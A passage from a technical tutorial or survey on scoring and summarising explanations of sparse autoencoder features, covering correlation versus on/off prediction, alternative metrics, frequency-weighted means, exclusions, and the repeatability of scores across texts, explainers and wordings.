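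$$\text{share} = \frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\text{CV}^2} \approx \frac{1}{1+\text{CV}^2}$$

The approximation holds for a feature that rarely fires. For such a feature, on/off prediction captures most of the variance only if the standard deviation of the non-zero activations is smaller than their mean, that is, if their coefficient of variation (CV) is below 1.

| Non-zero activations | CV² | Share captured by on/off prediction |
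|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 100% |
| Five 1s and six 2s | 0.10 | 91% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to a maximum | 0.33 | 75% |
| Exponential distribution | 1.00 | 50% |
| Log-normal distribution (logarithms have a standard deviation of 1) | 1.72 | 37% |
| Ten 1s and one 20 | 4.01 | 20% |

The square root of the share is the highest Pearson correlation that on/off predictions can reach. In the malaria example, this maximum is about 0.445, which is what the explanation "names of diseases" scores. The score is low because the explanation doesn't mention that the feature is far stronger on "malaria", not because it predicts activity in the wrong places.

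The share of variance that on/off prediction captures can depend on the SAE's design, even when the underlying signal is the same. Suppose the signal along a feature's direction is normally distributed and exceeds the feature's threshold on 1% of tokens. A standard (ReLU) SAE uses its bias to subtract the threshold, so the activation is only the excess, which is often close to zero. On/off prediction then captures about 54% of the variance. A JumpReLU SAE, another common design, outputs the full value once it exceeds the threshold. The active values are then all large and similar, and on/off prediction captures about 99%. Trained features may not follow a normal distribution, but the calculation shows that Paulo and colleagues' argument can be nearly exact for one SAE and barely true for another.

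*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) also provides evidence on whether networks can do without differences in activation strength. Quirke and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a network component's output from its input, with activations that could only be 0 or 1. These binary versions explained less of the variance than the ordinary ones and raised the language model's prediction error more when substituted for the original component.

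In one layer, the binary transcoder also had features active on more than half of all tokens, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved information from weak activations into these features. The experiment suggests that activation strengths carry information the model uses. It doesn't measure the on/off share for an existing feature, because training under the new constraint produced different features.

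*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a test that uses no new features. The test replaces each activation in the network with one of two levels and measures how well the model still performs its task. The cut-off between the levels lies a quarter, half or three quarters of the way from the lowest observed activation to the highest, and each level is the average of the activations on its side of the cut-off. A single large activation can therefore raise the cut-off. For the malaria feature, the possible cut-offs are 5, 10 and 15, and all three group the ten weak activations with the zeros.

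### What the Missing Labels Test overlooks

Pearson correlation passed the Missing Labels Test, which checks whether a score falls when a correct explanation loses a random half of its matches. The malaria feature shows how a metric can pass that test and still give the higher score to an overly narrow explanation.

| Tokens matched | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.445 |
| "Malaria" and five others | 0.502 |
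| Five others, without "malaria" | 0.108 |

Removing five correct matches raises the score as long as the peak remains. But Oikarinen and colleagues averaged each neuron's change in score over random draws, and a draw removes the peak half the time. For the malaria feature, the score averages about 0.31 over all possible draws, well below 0.445, so the feature would count as a success for Pearson correlation even though the score rises in nearly half of the draws.

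The average isn't reassuring, because real explanations are unlikely to lose matches at random. Many explainers are given mainly a feature's strongest examples, so an explanation that is too narrow is likely to cover the strongest activation and miss the weaker ones. A stricter version of the test would remove the matches with the weakest activations first. Pearson correlation would fail this version on the malaria feature, where the second row of the table shows the result of removing the five weakest matches.

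The simulated half of the original test could not have revealed the problem because its ideal neurons have only activations of 0 and 1. For such features, Pearson correlation always falls when correct matches disappear.

### Whether strong activations deserve the weight

A high score for "malaria" would be reasonable if nearly all of the feature's effect on the network came from the peak. Oikarinen and Weng studied a similar question in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set the activation of one channel at a time to zero (a channel is a neuron applied at every position in the image). For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they measured the change in the classifier's accuracy and loss, each as a fraction of its total over all images. The channel's impact $I_k$ on an image is the average of these two values, with signs chosen so that a helpful channel gets a positive value.

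They ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel and computed the share of its total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta|D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j} |I_k(x_j)|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of images and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th strongest activation. If every image had the same impact, the share of impact would equal the share of images.

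| Strongest images included | Share of the channel's impact | Impact per image, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| 2% | 10% | 5.1 times |
| 10% | 31% | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 77% | 1.5 times |

Strong activations mattered more per image, especially in later layers. The top 10% of images accounted for 12% of the impact in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers. But an explanation based on the 15 strongest images, as in the earlier method MILAN, covers only about 0.25% of the channel's impact.

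These percentages don't transfer directly to SAE features. Oikarinen and Weng used a channel's average activation over a whole image, which is rarely exactly zero, so weakly activating images could contribute to the total. An SAE feature's impact must come entirely from the tokens where it is active, because setting it to zero elsewhere changes nothing. Setting a channel to zero also removes any constant part of its signal, which affects every image, whereas constants don't affect correlation. Replacing the activation with its mean instead would have made the channel's impact easier to compare with correlation.

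For a sparse feature, the choice is how to weight the active tokens against each other. In the malaria example, the peak token gets 9% of the weight if all active tokens count equally, 67% if each is weighted by its activation, and 98% if each is weighted by its squared activation, as correlation roughly does.

One argument for weighting by activation is that an SAE adds each feature's direction to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Weighting by squared activation fits small effects on the output, because the divergence between two sets of output probabilities grows roughly with the square of a small change in the network's internal state. This relation may not hold at the activation peaks, where the changes are largest.

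Oikarinen and Weng's results give some support to squared weighting. They scored explanations by correlation and by Bills and colleagues' ablation score, adapted to measure the effect on the classifier's loss. Across explanation methods, the ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation, so correlation predicted the effect on the output well. But activations averaged over an image are probably less uneven than an SAE feature's activations on single tokens, so this agreement may not extend to features with extreme peaks.

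The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that a feature is more than its highest activating examples, using a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge at very high activations. A commenter agreed but added that activation strength still matters, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The commenter gave no figures, but proposed scoring an explanation by the feature's total activation on the tokens that fit it, divided by its total activation on all tokens.

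The same comment explains why weak activations matter. Another feature might combine the Golden Gate Bridge feature with one for positive sentiment. Someone who understood the bridge feature only at high activations would not understand the combined feature when both inputs are weakly active.

Weak activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. One ordinary transcoder feature that Quirke and colleagues examined was active in Python documentation strings in the top seven deciles of its activation range, and in many contexts unrelated to code in the lower deciles. One of Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 channels responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. An explanation that mentions only skiing describes the channel's strongest activations correctly but omits its response to dog-like animals.

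### Explanations that include strength

An explanation can cover the whole range of activations by assigning different strengths to different concepts, as Oikarinen and Weng do in their Linear Explanations. They first estimate the probability that each concept in a large list is present in each image, using either existing labels or the image-and-text model SigLIP. They then fit the neuron's activations as a weighted sum of these probabilities, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. Finally, a search adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would not improve the fit enough.

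The predicted activation for image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $c_i$ is a concept and $w_i$ its weight. The scorer was a different SigLIP model, because an explainer and a scorer that share a misunderstanding could produce a high score together. On neurons near the end of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The average ablation score, which would be 1 for perfect predictions, rose from 0.02 to 0.07. Most of these neurons' effect on the classifier therefore remained unexplained.

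Peaks still influence this approach because the fit minimises squared error. For a feature like the malaria one, it would first add the concept that matches the peak, and might stop before adding the others. Oikarinen and Weng also discuss a 2023 method that splits a neuron's range into five parts and explains each separately. They find its explanations hard to understand, with 15 interacting concepts per neuron.

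### Remedies in the scoring

The remaining remedies keep the same explanation but change how the researcher computes its score. The table shows the results of applying several of them to the malaria feature. As before, the scorer predicts the same strength for every token that an explanation matches.

| Score | "Malaria" | "Diseases other than malaria" | "Names of diseases" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.988 | 0.152 | 0.445 |
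| Pearson, activations capped at 5 | 0.846 | 0.531 | 0.763 |
| Pearson, activations capped at 3 | 0.689 | 0.723 | 0.898 |
| Pearson, log(1 + activation) | 0.812 | 0.581 | 0.800 |
| Share of total activation matched | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.167 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| Spearman, active tokens only | 1.000 | −1.000 | Undefined |

Capping the activations or taking their logarithm reduces the influence of a peak without ignoring it, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of cap or units. With a cap of 5, "malaria" gets the best score of the three explanations, and with a cap of 3 it gets the worst. A cap of 1 would turn the activations into on/off labels. The logarithm depends on the units of the activations. If the feature's activations were 100 and 2,000 instead of 1 and 20, its Pearson correlation with each explanation would not change, but the correlation computed on logarithms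 would fall to 0.46 for "malaria" and rise to 0.89 for "diseases other than malaria". Dividing by the feature's median non-zero activation first would remove this dependence. None of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested uses a logarithm or a cap on the activations, so there is no comparable evidence that either would identify correct explanations better.

The share of a feature's total activation that an explanation matches is a form of recall that gives stronger activations more weight. Like ordinary recall, it doesn't count false alarms, so it needs to be paired with a metric that does. The blog comment proposed the weighted version but reported no test of it.

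**Accuracy by activation quantile.** Paulo and colleagues applied this remedy to real SAE features. They plotted detection and fuzzing accuracy for each decile of activation strength, with a separate value for inactive text. The plots showed a weakness in explanations written from the strongest examples that a single overall score would have hidden. A similar plot for the Python feature should show a drop in accuracy below the top seven deciles.

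Firing and strength can be scored separately. F1, which passed both label tests, measures how well an explanation identifies the active tokens. A rank correlation computed only on the active tokens measures how well it predicts which of them are stronger. Both scores are needed because F1 ignores strength, and the rank correlation gives "malaria" a perfect score although it misses ten active tokens. "Names of diseases" has a perfect F1 but no rank correlation, because it predicts the same strength for every active token. An explanation such as "names of diseases, above all malaria" would score 1 on both.

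The evidence for this pair is incomplete because Oikarinen and colleagues did not test a rank correlation restricted to active inputs. Zhang and Wang's ordering task, in which a scorer ranks three texts by activation, is closely related and detected swapped strengths, but their 80 features were synthetic. The strength score also needs enough active tokens to be reliable. With only 20, an explanation unrelated to strength would get a rank correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 95% of the time.

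## Summarising the scores of many features: mean, median, spread and extremes

Once every feature has a score, the researcher has to describe hundreds or thousands of scores in a few numbers. The table lists the usual summaries.

| Summary | Use it to find | Does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score | Separate groups of good and bad features |
| Median | The score of the middle feature | How bad the lower half is |
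| Standard deviation | How much features differ | Whether the spread comes from two groups or a few outliers |
| Quantiles | How good the worst or best tenth is | The shape between the chosen quantiles |
| Minimum and maximum | The worst and best scores in the sample | How common such scores are |
| Share above a threshold | How many features are good enough for a purpose | How far the others fall short |
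| Histogram | How many features have each score | How often those features are active |

### Scores with and without limits

A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so one feature out of 100 can change the mean by at most 0.02. For accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.01. Outliers are therefore a minor problem for these scores, but the mean can still hide separate groups of good and bad features, as in the first section. The median may not reflect how badly a large group scores. If 51 features score 0.9 and 49 score 0, the median is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if those 49 scored 0.8.

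Prediction errors have no upper limit, so a single feature can greatly raise the mean. If five features have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 50, the median is 0.02, which is close to four of the errors, while the mean is 10.0, which is far from all five. The error of 50 still needs investigating, since it could come from a bug, a useless explanation or a feature whose activations run into the hundreds. Reporting the maximum beside the median lets readers see such errors.

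Explained variance removes the differences in scale, but it has no lower limit. If 99 features score 0.8 and one scores −100, the mean is −0.21. The ablation score has the same weakness.

Guo and colleagues had a similar problem because they use a ratio of two measures of a feature's effect, and this ratio becomes very large when the second measure is close to zero. They take the median ratio within each task and then average the medians, so every task counts equally. The medians limit the influence of individual features, but one unusual task can still change the final average.

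Raw activations also have no upper limit, and their scale differs from feature to feature. He et al. compared explainers partly by the mean activation their explanations produced. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, texts based on Claude's explanations reached half of the feature's maximum slightly more often than texts based on GPT-5's (40.0% against 38.9%), but their mean activation on the strongest texts was lower (24.7 against 26.2). Features with large activations count for more in the mean, which may be why the order changed. The scale also differs between models. The best explainer's mean was about 7 on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 164 on one layer of Gemma-2-27B, so these means are useful only for comparing explainers on the same features.

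The number after a ± sign can be a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation describes how much scores differ between features. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is and, unlike the standard deviation, shrinks as more features are measured. With 100 randomly chosen features and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03. A reader who mistakes 0.03 for the standard deviation will think that the features' scores are nearly all alike.

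### Best scores and thresholds

The best score in a sample rises with the number of features tested, even if every explanation is worthless. Suppose a scorer guesses on 100 passages per feature. Its average accuracy is 0.50, but the best feature should score about 0.58 out of 10 features, 0.63 out of 100, 0.66 out of 1,000 and 0.69 out of 10,000. The lowest score falls in the same way.

The effect is larger when each score depends on fewer passages. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores each feature by the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions on only 14 short passages. A scorer that guessed would get all 14 right once in 16,384 attempts on average, so guessing alone would give an SAE with 16,384 features, a common size, an average of one perfect score.

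Examples chosen from the top of a list have the same problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the highest-scoring of 200 features as examples. Such examples show that good features exist, but readers also need to know how many features they were chosen from. Bills and colleagues found a thousand neurons with scores of at least 0.8, which would look impressive if readers didn't know that the total was 307,200.

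The share of features that reach a threshold score does not rise just because more features are tested. It can help decide, for example, whether enough features are clear enough to use in a later study. However, the result can depend heavily on the threshold. If every feature scores 0.79 and the threshold is 0.80, the share is 0%, but raising every score by 0.01 makes it 100%.

The threshold should also account for chance and the size of the test. A SAEBench score can only change in steps of 1/14, so a threshold of 0.90 allows one mistake and 0.95 allows none. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, the scorer must find which of five excerpts does not activate the feature, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

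The study counts a feature as interpretable if the scorer is right at least half the time. Even with only 24 trials, guessing would achieve this for at most about one in 1,000 features. The released code also contains a weaker criterion, which requires only a result better than chance at the 5% level. By that criterion, 61 of 141 features are interpretable. Meeting it shows that the scorer detected some pattern, but the scorer may still be far from recognising the feature reliably.

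### Weighting features by how often they are active

A plain mean counts every feature equally, whether it is active on one token in a million or one in three. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that removing a frequent feature that nobody can interpret should count for more than removing a rare one, because someone who looks at the features active on a prompt will mostly see frequent ones.

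An extreme example is an SAE in which nearly every feature responds to one particular pair of neighbouring tokens and is therefore easy to explain. A much smaller group, with one feature for each dimension of the model's internal state, reconstructs everything else. With enough token-pair features, the unweighted mean score would be excellent even though the small group did most of the reconstruction.

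Smith and colleagues therefore recommend plotting a frequency-weighted mean beside the plain one. With $s_i$ for the score of feature $i$ and $\pi_i$ for its firing rate, it is

$$\bar s_w = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i s_i}{\sum_i \pi_i} = \bar s + \frac{\text{Cov}(\pi, s)}{\bar\pi}$$

The second form gives the difference between the weighted mean and the plain mean $\bar s$. This difference depends on the covariance between firing rate and score, so the weighted mean is lower whenever features that fire more often tend to score worse.

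Suppose that an SAE has 1,000 features of two kinds:

| Number of features | Firing rate | Score | Share of features | Share of non-zero activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 99% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.1 | 1% | 95% |

The plain mean is 0.892 and the median is 0.9. The weighted mean is

$$\frac{990 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.1}{990 \times 0.0001 + 10 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.289}{2.099} \approx 0.138$$

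Both means are correct, but they weight features differently. The mean score is 0.892 when every feature in the SAE counts equally, and 0.138 when each feature is weighted by how often it activates in the text.

The weighted mean is harder to estimate from a sample of features. A random sample of 100 from this SAE has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten frequent features, in which case the sample's weighted mean is 0.9. If it contains at least one, the weighted mean is 0.14 or less. It is better to draw features with probability proportional to their firing rates and take a plain mean of their scores, or to score all the frequent features and only a sample of the rest.

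### How weighting changed a comparison of SAEs

Smith and colleagues tested whether a change in training could remove very frequent features. The usual sparsity penalty for JumpReLU SAEs depends only on the average number of active features per token, so it is the same whether 100 features are each active on 1% of tokens or ten are each active on 10%. The team added a term that grows with the square of a feature's firing rate, which makes the penalty larger in the second case.

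They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and compared the ordinary and modified JumpReLU designs with TopK and Gated SAEs. Each feature's score was the Spearman correlation described earlier.

Unweighted mean scores showed no clear pattern, though TopK and Gated SAEs scored slightly higher and the JumpReLU designs slightly lower. With frequency weighting, nearly all the SAEs scored lower as the number of active features per token increased, but the JumpReLU designs' scores rose again at the highest counts. The modified JumpReLU design tended to score higher than the ordinary one, although Gated SAEs appeared to do best when few features were active.

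Frequent features scored lower on average than rare ones at every level of sparsity, so weighting gave the low scores more influence, which helps explain the change. The modified SAEs still had some features that were both frequent and interpretable.

Smith and colleagues were unsure that their change was an improvement, because the new penalty might have split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret. The weighted mean guards fairly well against mistaking such a split for an improvement. If each of the ten frequent features in the example were split into ten features with a firing rate of 2% and a score of 0.1, the weighted mean would still be 0.138. Splitting would therefore raise the weighted mean only if it also made the parts easier to explain.

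Firing rates depend on the text, so the weighted mean does too. For SAEs fine-tuned on chat data, Smith and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active in chat and found the results hard to interpret because the scores depended so much on the dataset. Two papers that use different text collections could report different weighted means for the same SAE, even with identical feature scores.

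Weighting by frequency is also unsuitable for some purposes. A feature active on one token in a million contributes almost nothing to the weighted mean, but it may be the one that someone looking for a rare behaviour needs.

*Frequency matching* is an alternative for comparing two groups of features. Zhang and Wang ranked features by a property they call dominance and compared the first quarter with the rest. The first quarter's accuracy was 1.59 percentage points lower, but its features also had different firing rates. They then paired first-quarter features with features from the other quarters whose firing rates were within five percentile points. The gap grew to 2.45 points, so firing rate did not account for it. However, only 55% of the first-quarter features had a match, and the matched result describes only those.

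Matching groups of features by firing frequency can also select the wrong features to study. An early comparison of two groups of Boltz-1 features found no difference between them, but matching had restricted both groups to high firing rates, where almost no feature was clearly interpretable.

### Frequent features that are hard to put into words

A low score for a frequent feature may reflect the limits of a short explanation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions these features occupy from the model's internal states, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no frequent features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new SAE still learned frequent ones. This suggests that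 the frequent features come from the model and are not an accident of SAE training.

Several kinds of feature have an identifiable role. Some track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or document. Others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token, and are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them. A scorer is unlikely to score some of these well. For example, a 32-token excerpt from the middle of a document doesn't show how far away the beginning is.

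Another group of features seems to change meaning with the context. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues strengthened each feature of a pair while the model continued a text, and asked another model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs on which this worked best, its answer was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

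A single explanation for all contexts would score poorly on such a feature, even if the feature has a clear role in each text. Sun and colleagues do not prove that the features work this way, and they say a general property too abstract to describe is also possible. Either way, a low frequency-weighted mean shows that short explanations leave much of the SAE's activity unexplained, but not that the SAE has learned the wrong features.

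### How exclusions change the mean

A summary score depends on which features researchers score. They usually leave out *dead* features, which never activate on the test texts or do so too rarely to test. Leaving them out hardly changes the summary if they are few. Korznikov and colleagues excluded features with firing rates below one in a million, which removed 0.1% of features from their ordinary SAEs and at most 1% from the variants they compared.

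Dead features matter much more in *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trains one SAE on states from several layers, choosing for each token the layer that matters most to the model's prediction. GPT-4o rated the consistency of 100 features per method from 1 to 5. The average was 4.44 for the new method, 4.16 for a crosscoder and 4.15 for a TopK SAE. The last two averages are nearly equal, but only 8.8% of the crosscoder's features were ever active, compared with 97.0% of the TopK SAE's.

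Zeng and colleagues also required a feature to exceed an activation of 15 and be active in at least four contexts. ScopeSAE had 5,319 such features and the TopK SAE had 2,916. The paper calls these features interpretable, although the count doesn't involve rating what they mean. The activation cut-off is also in each SAE's own units, so an SAE with generally larger activations will keep more features for that reason alone.

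Other filters remove features for which the test would not work. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features activate on new texts that resemble their activating examples. They kept a feature only if it had 15 activating examples in two million tokens and at least 90% of the examples still activated it after shortening. These rules removed 35% of features on average from smaller SAEs. Among larger SAEs, they removed 51% at a width of about 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million.

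Average sensitivity in the larger set fell from 0.92–0.94 in the narrowest SAEs to 0.85–0.87 in the widest. Tian and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for firing rate, but they acknowledge that the filters favour common and simple features. In the widest SAEs, 79% of features are missing, so if the measured mean is 0.86, the mean over all features could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97. For the narrowest SAEs, the range is 0.46 to 0.97. Because these ranges overlap, the results establish a decline only among features that pass the filters.

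When a study replaces the features it excludes, readers can't tell from the final count alone how many were excluded. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares features that stop being active when an adjective joins a noun with features that stay active. It drops a feature if no activations remain after the strongest are set aside, and draws extra candidates so that up to 100 features per group still get a score.

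Excluding features because they score badly affects the summary most directly. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BAE, a network similar to an SAE but with features that are either on or off. A feature's score is the share of its held-out activating tokens that GPT-4.1 labels as fitting the explanation, so it measures only recall.

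In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, BAE had the most active features, 5,464, but their mean score, 0.382, was lower than the means for the Top-k and Gated ReLU SAEs. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues kept only BAE's 3,500 best features, which raised its mean to 0.574, the highest of all the methods. They did not remove the low-scoring features of the other methods. The table shows how the ranking depends on which features are included. The second and fourth rows are published results, and the other rows are calculated from the published counts and means.

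| Features in the mean | BAE | Top-k | Gated ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,192, with inactive features counted as 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Active features | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Active features with a score above 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Best 3,500 for BAE, all active features for the others | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Removing zero scores from every method leaves BAE in third place. In layer 14, the features the paper excluded were almost exactly those that scored zero, and excluding them raised BAE's mean from 0.323 to 0.496. The same exclusion would raise the Top-k SAE's mean from 0.418 to 0.564.

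Cho and colleagues argue that BAE finds additional features whose meaning is not apparent from the tokens, and that these lower its mean score. The first row of the table gives some support to the claim that BAE finds more features in total. Counting each method's features above the same fixed score would show that advantage without removing any features.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

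Papers often use the mean to support a claim that two SAEs are equally interpretable. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains features to change smoothly along a text and finds that their SAEBench scores are nearly equal to those of two standard designs. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training method meant to stop SAEs from dividing one concept among several features, and finds that it has no significant effect on interpretability. Similar means are a reasonable sign that a method has not broadly reduced interpretability, but they could also occur if some features improved and others got worse.

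Some papers add a third average, over layers. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a score for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M and an average gain of 3.8% for its new training method. The per-layer scores let readers check whether the gain came from a few layers.

The table lists the main summaries of feature scores in twelve papers.

| Work | Year | Features behind the summary | Main summary |
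|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | 2025 | Features from each of 12 layers | Score per layer, average gain |
| Tian and colleagues | 2025 | 1,000 or 2,500 per SAE, before filters | Mean, histogram, counts beyond thresholds |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 2025 | Random 100 of 1,000 scored | Mean |
| *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* | 2025 | SAEBench sample | One score per SAE |
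| Korznikov and colleagues | 2026 | 200 random live features | Mean, share above 0.7 for one variant |
| Cho and colleagues | 2026 | All active features | Mean, counts, plots of the distribution |
| *C²R* | 2026 | 128 per SAE | One score per SAE |
| He and colleagues | 2026 | Features not used in training the explainer | Means, including raw activations |
| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | 2026 | Up to 100 per group and layer | Mean per group |
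| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | 2026 | 141 of 150 sampled | Features with accuracy of at least 0.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2026 | 100 per method | Mean rating, count passing a filter |
| Zhang and Wang | 2026 | First quarter by dominance and the rest | Difference in mean accuracy, with 95% interval |

The mean is usually the main figure reported, but additional summaries often lead to a different interpretation. Tian and colleagues found that 1,347 of 2,061 features in one SAE had SAEBench scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of those activated on half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity alone would not have revealed these features.

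In the text of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues report mean scores of 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for a variant whose directions stay close to random starting values. For a variant with random activation patterns, they instead report that about 30% of features score above 0.7. A mean cannot be compared directly with a share above a threshold, so reporting both for all three would make them easier to compare.

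### A model results table

The results below are for two hypothetical methods whose features have the same mean F1 score. For each method, the researcher drew features at random until 100 had enough activations to score.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Features drawn to obtain 100 scores | 104 | 125 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation across features | 0.11 | 0.39 |
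| 10% and 90% quantiles | 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.10 and 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.10 and 1.00 |
| Share scoring at least 0.8 | 10% | 50% |
| Frequency-weighted mean | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Mean with unscored features counted as 0 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The full distributions fit in a few more rows:

| Feature score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
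| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 30 |

All of Method A's features and 70 of Method B's are active on 0.1% of tokens. Method B's 30 lowest-scoring features are active on 1%, which is why its weighted mean is low. Method B is the better choice for someone who needs only a few features with dependable explanations and can restrict themselves to the high scorers. Method A is better for interpreting what is active on an ordinary prompt, since most of Method B's activations belong to features with nearly useless explanations. Neither choice is safe until the researcher knows how much these numbers would change with other features, texts or scorers. Van der Ben and colleagues found this variation to be large.

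## Checking that scores repeat before comparing two methods

Repeating a test on different texts will give somewhat different scores. If scores vary more between repeats than between two methods, one run of each method is weak evidence about which is better. In a July 2026 study, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much feature scores depend on the texts, the explainer and the explanation's wording, and compared these effects with the differences between SAE designs.

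### Five experiments on two models

Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for one layer of Pythia-160M and one layer of Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. In each experiment they changed only one factor.

| Factor | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Text collection | The Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Random draw | Five draws of 10 texts from each feature's 100 strongest |
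| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |
| SAE design | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, standard ReLU |

The first four experiments scored the same features several times. The fifth used different SAEs, which have different features, so it could compare only the overall distributions of scores.

Each feature got a score for simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations all belong to the concept in its explanation. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the purity score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for predicting those ratings from the feature's activation. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

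### Three measures of repeatability

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. If each feature gets the same score every time, the ICC is 1. If repeated scores of one feature differ as much as scores of different features, the ICC is about 0. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

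*Top-k overlap* measures whether two runs pick the same best features. It is the number of features in both top-$k$ lists divided by the number in at least one of them. With $N$ features, two random lists have an overlap of about $k/(2N-k)$. Dividing the observed overlap by this value gives the *lift*, which is 1 for random selection.

*Variance decomposition* splits the variance of all the scores into parts, such as one for features, one for draws and a remainder.

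Suppose four features score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on one draw of texts. The table shows three possible results of a second draw.

| | Same scores | All 0.2 lower | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the second draw | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Mean of the second draw | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| ICC for agreement | 1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| ICC for consistency | 1 | 1 | 0 |
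| Overlap of the top two | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Lift | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Variance from features | 100% | 77% | 0% |
| Variance from the draw | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Remainder | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The reordered scores have the same mean as the originals but an ICC of 0. When all the scores fall by 0.2, the agreement version of the ICC treats the fall as unwanted variance, while the consistency version ignores any shift that affects all features equally. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when such shifts are present. Such a shift does no harm if the scores are only used to rank features, a distinction that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) also makes for language models that grade learners' answers.

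### Steady means and unsteady features

The table gives the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Factor | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
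| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

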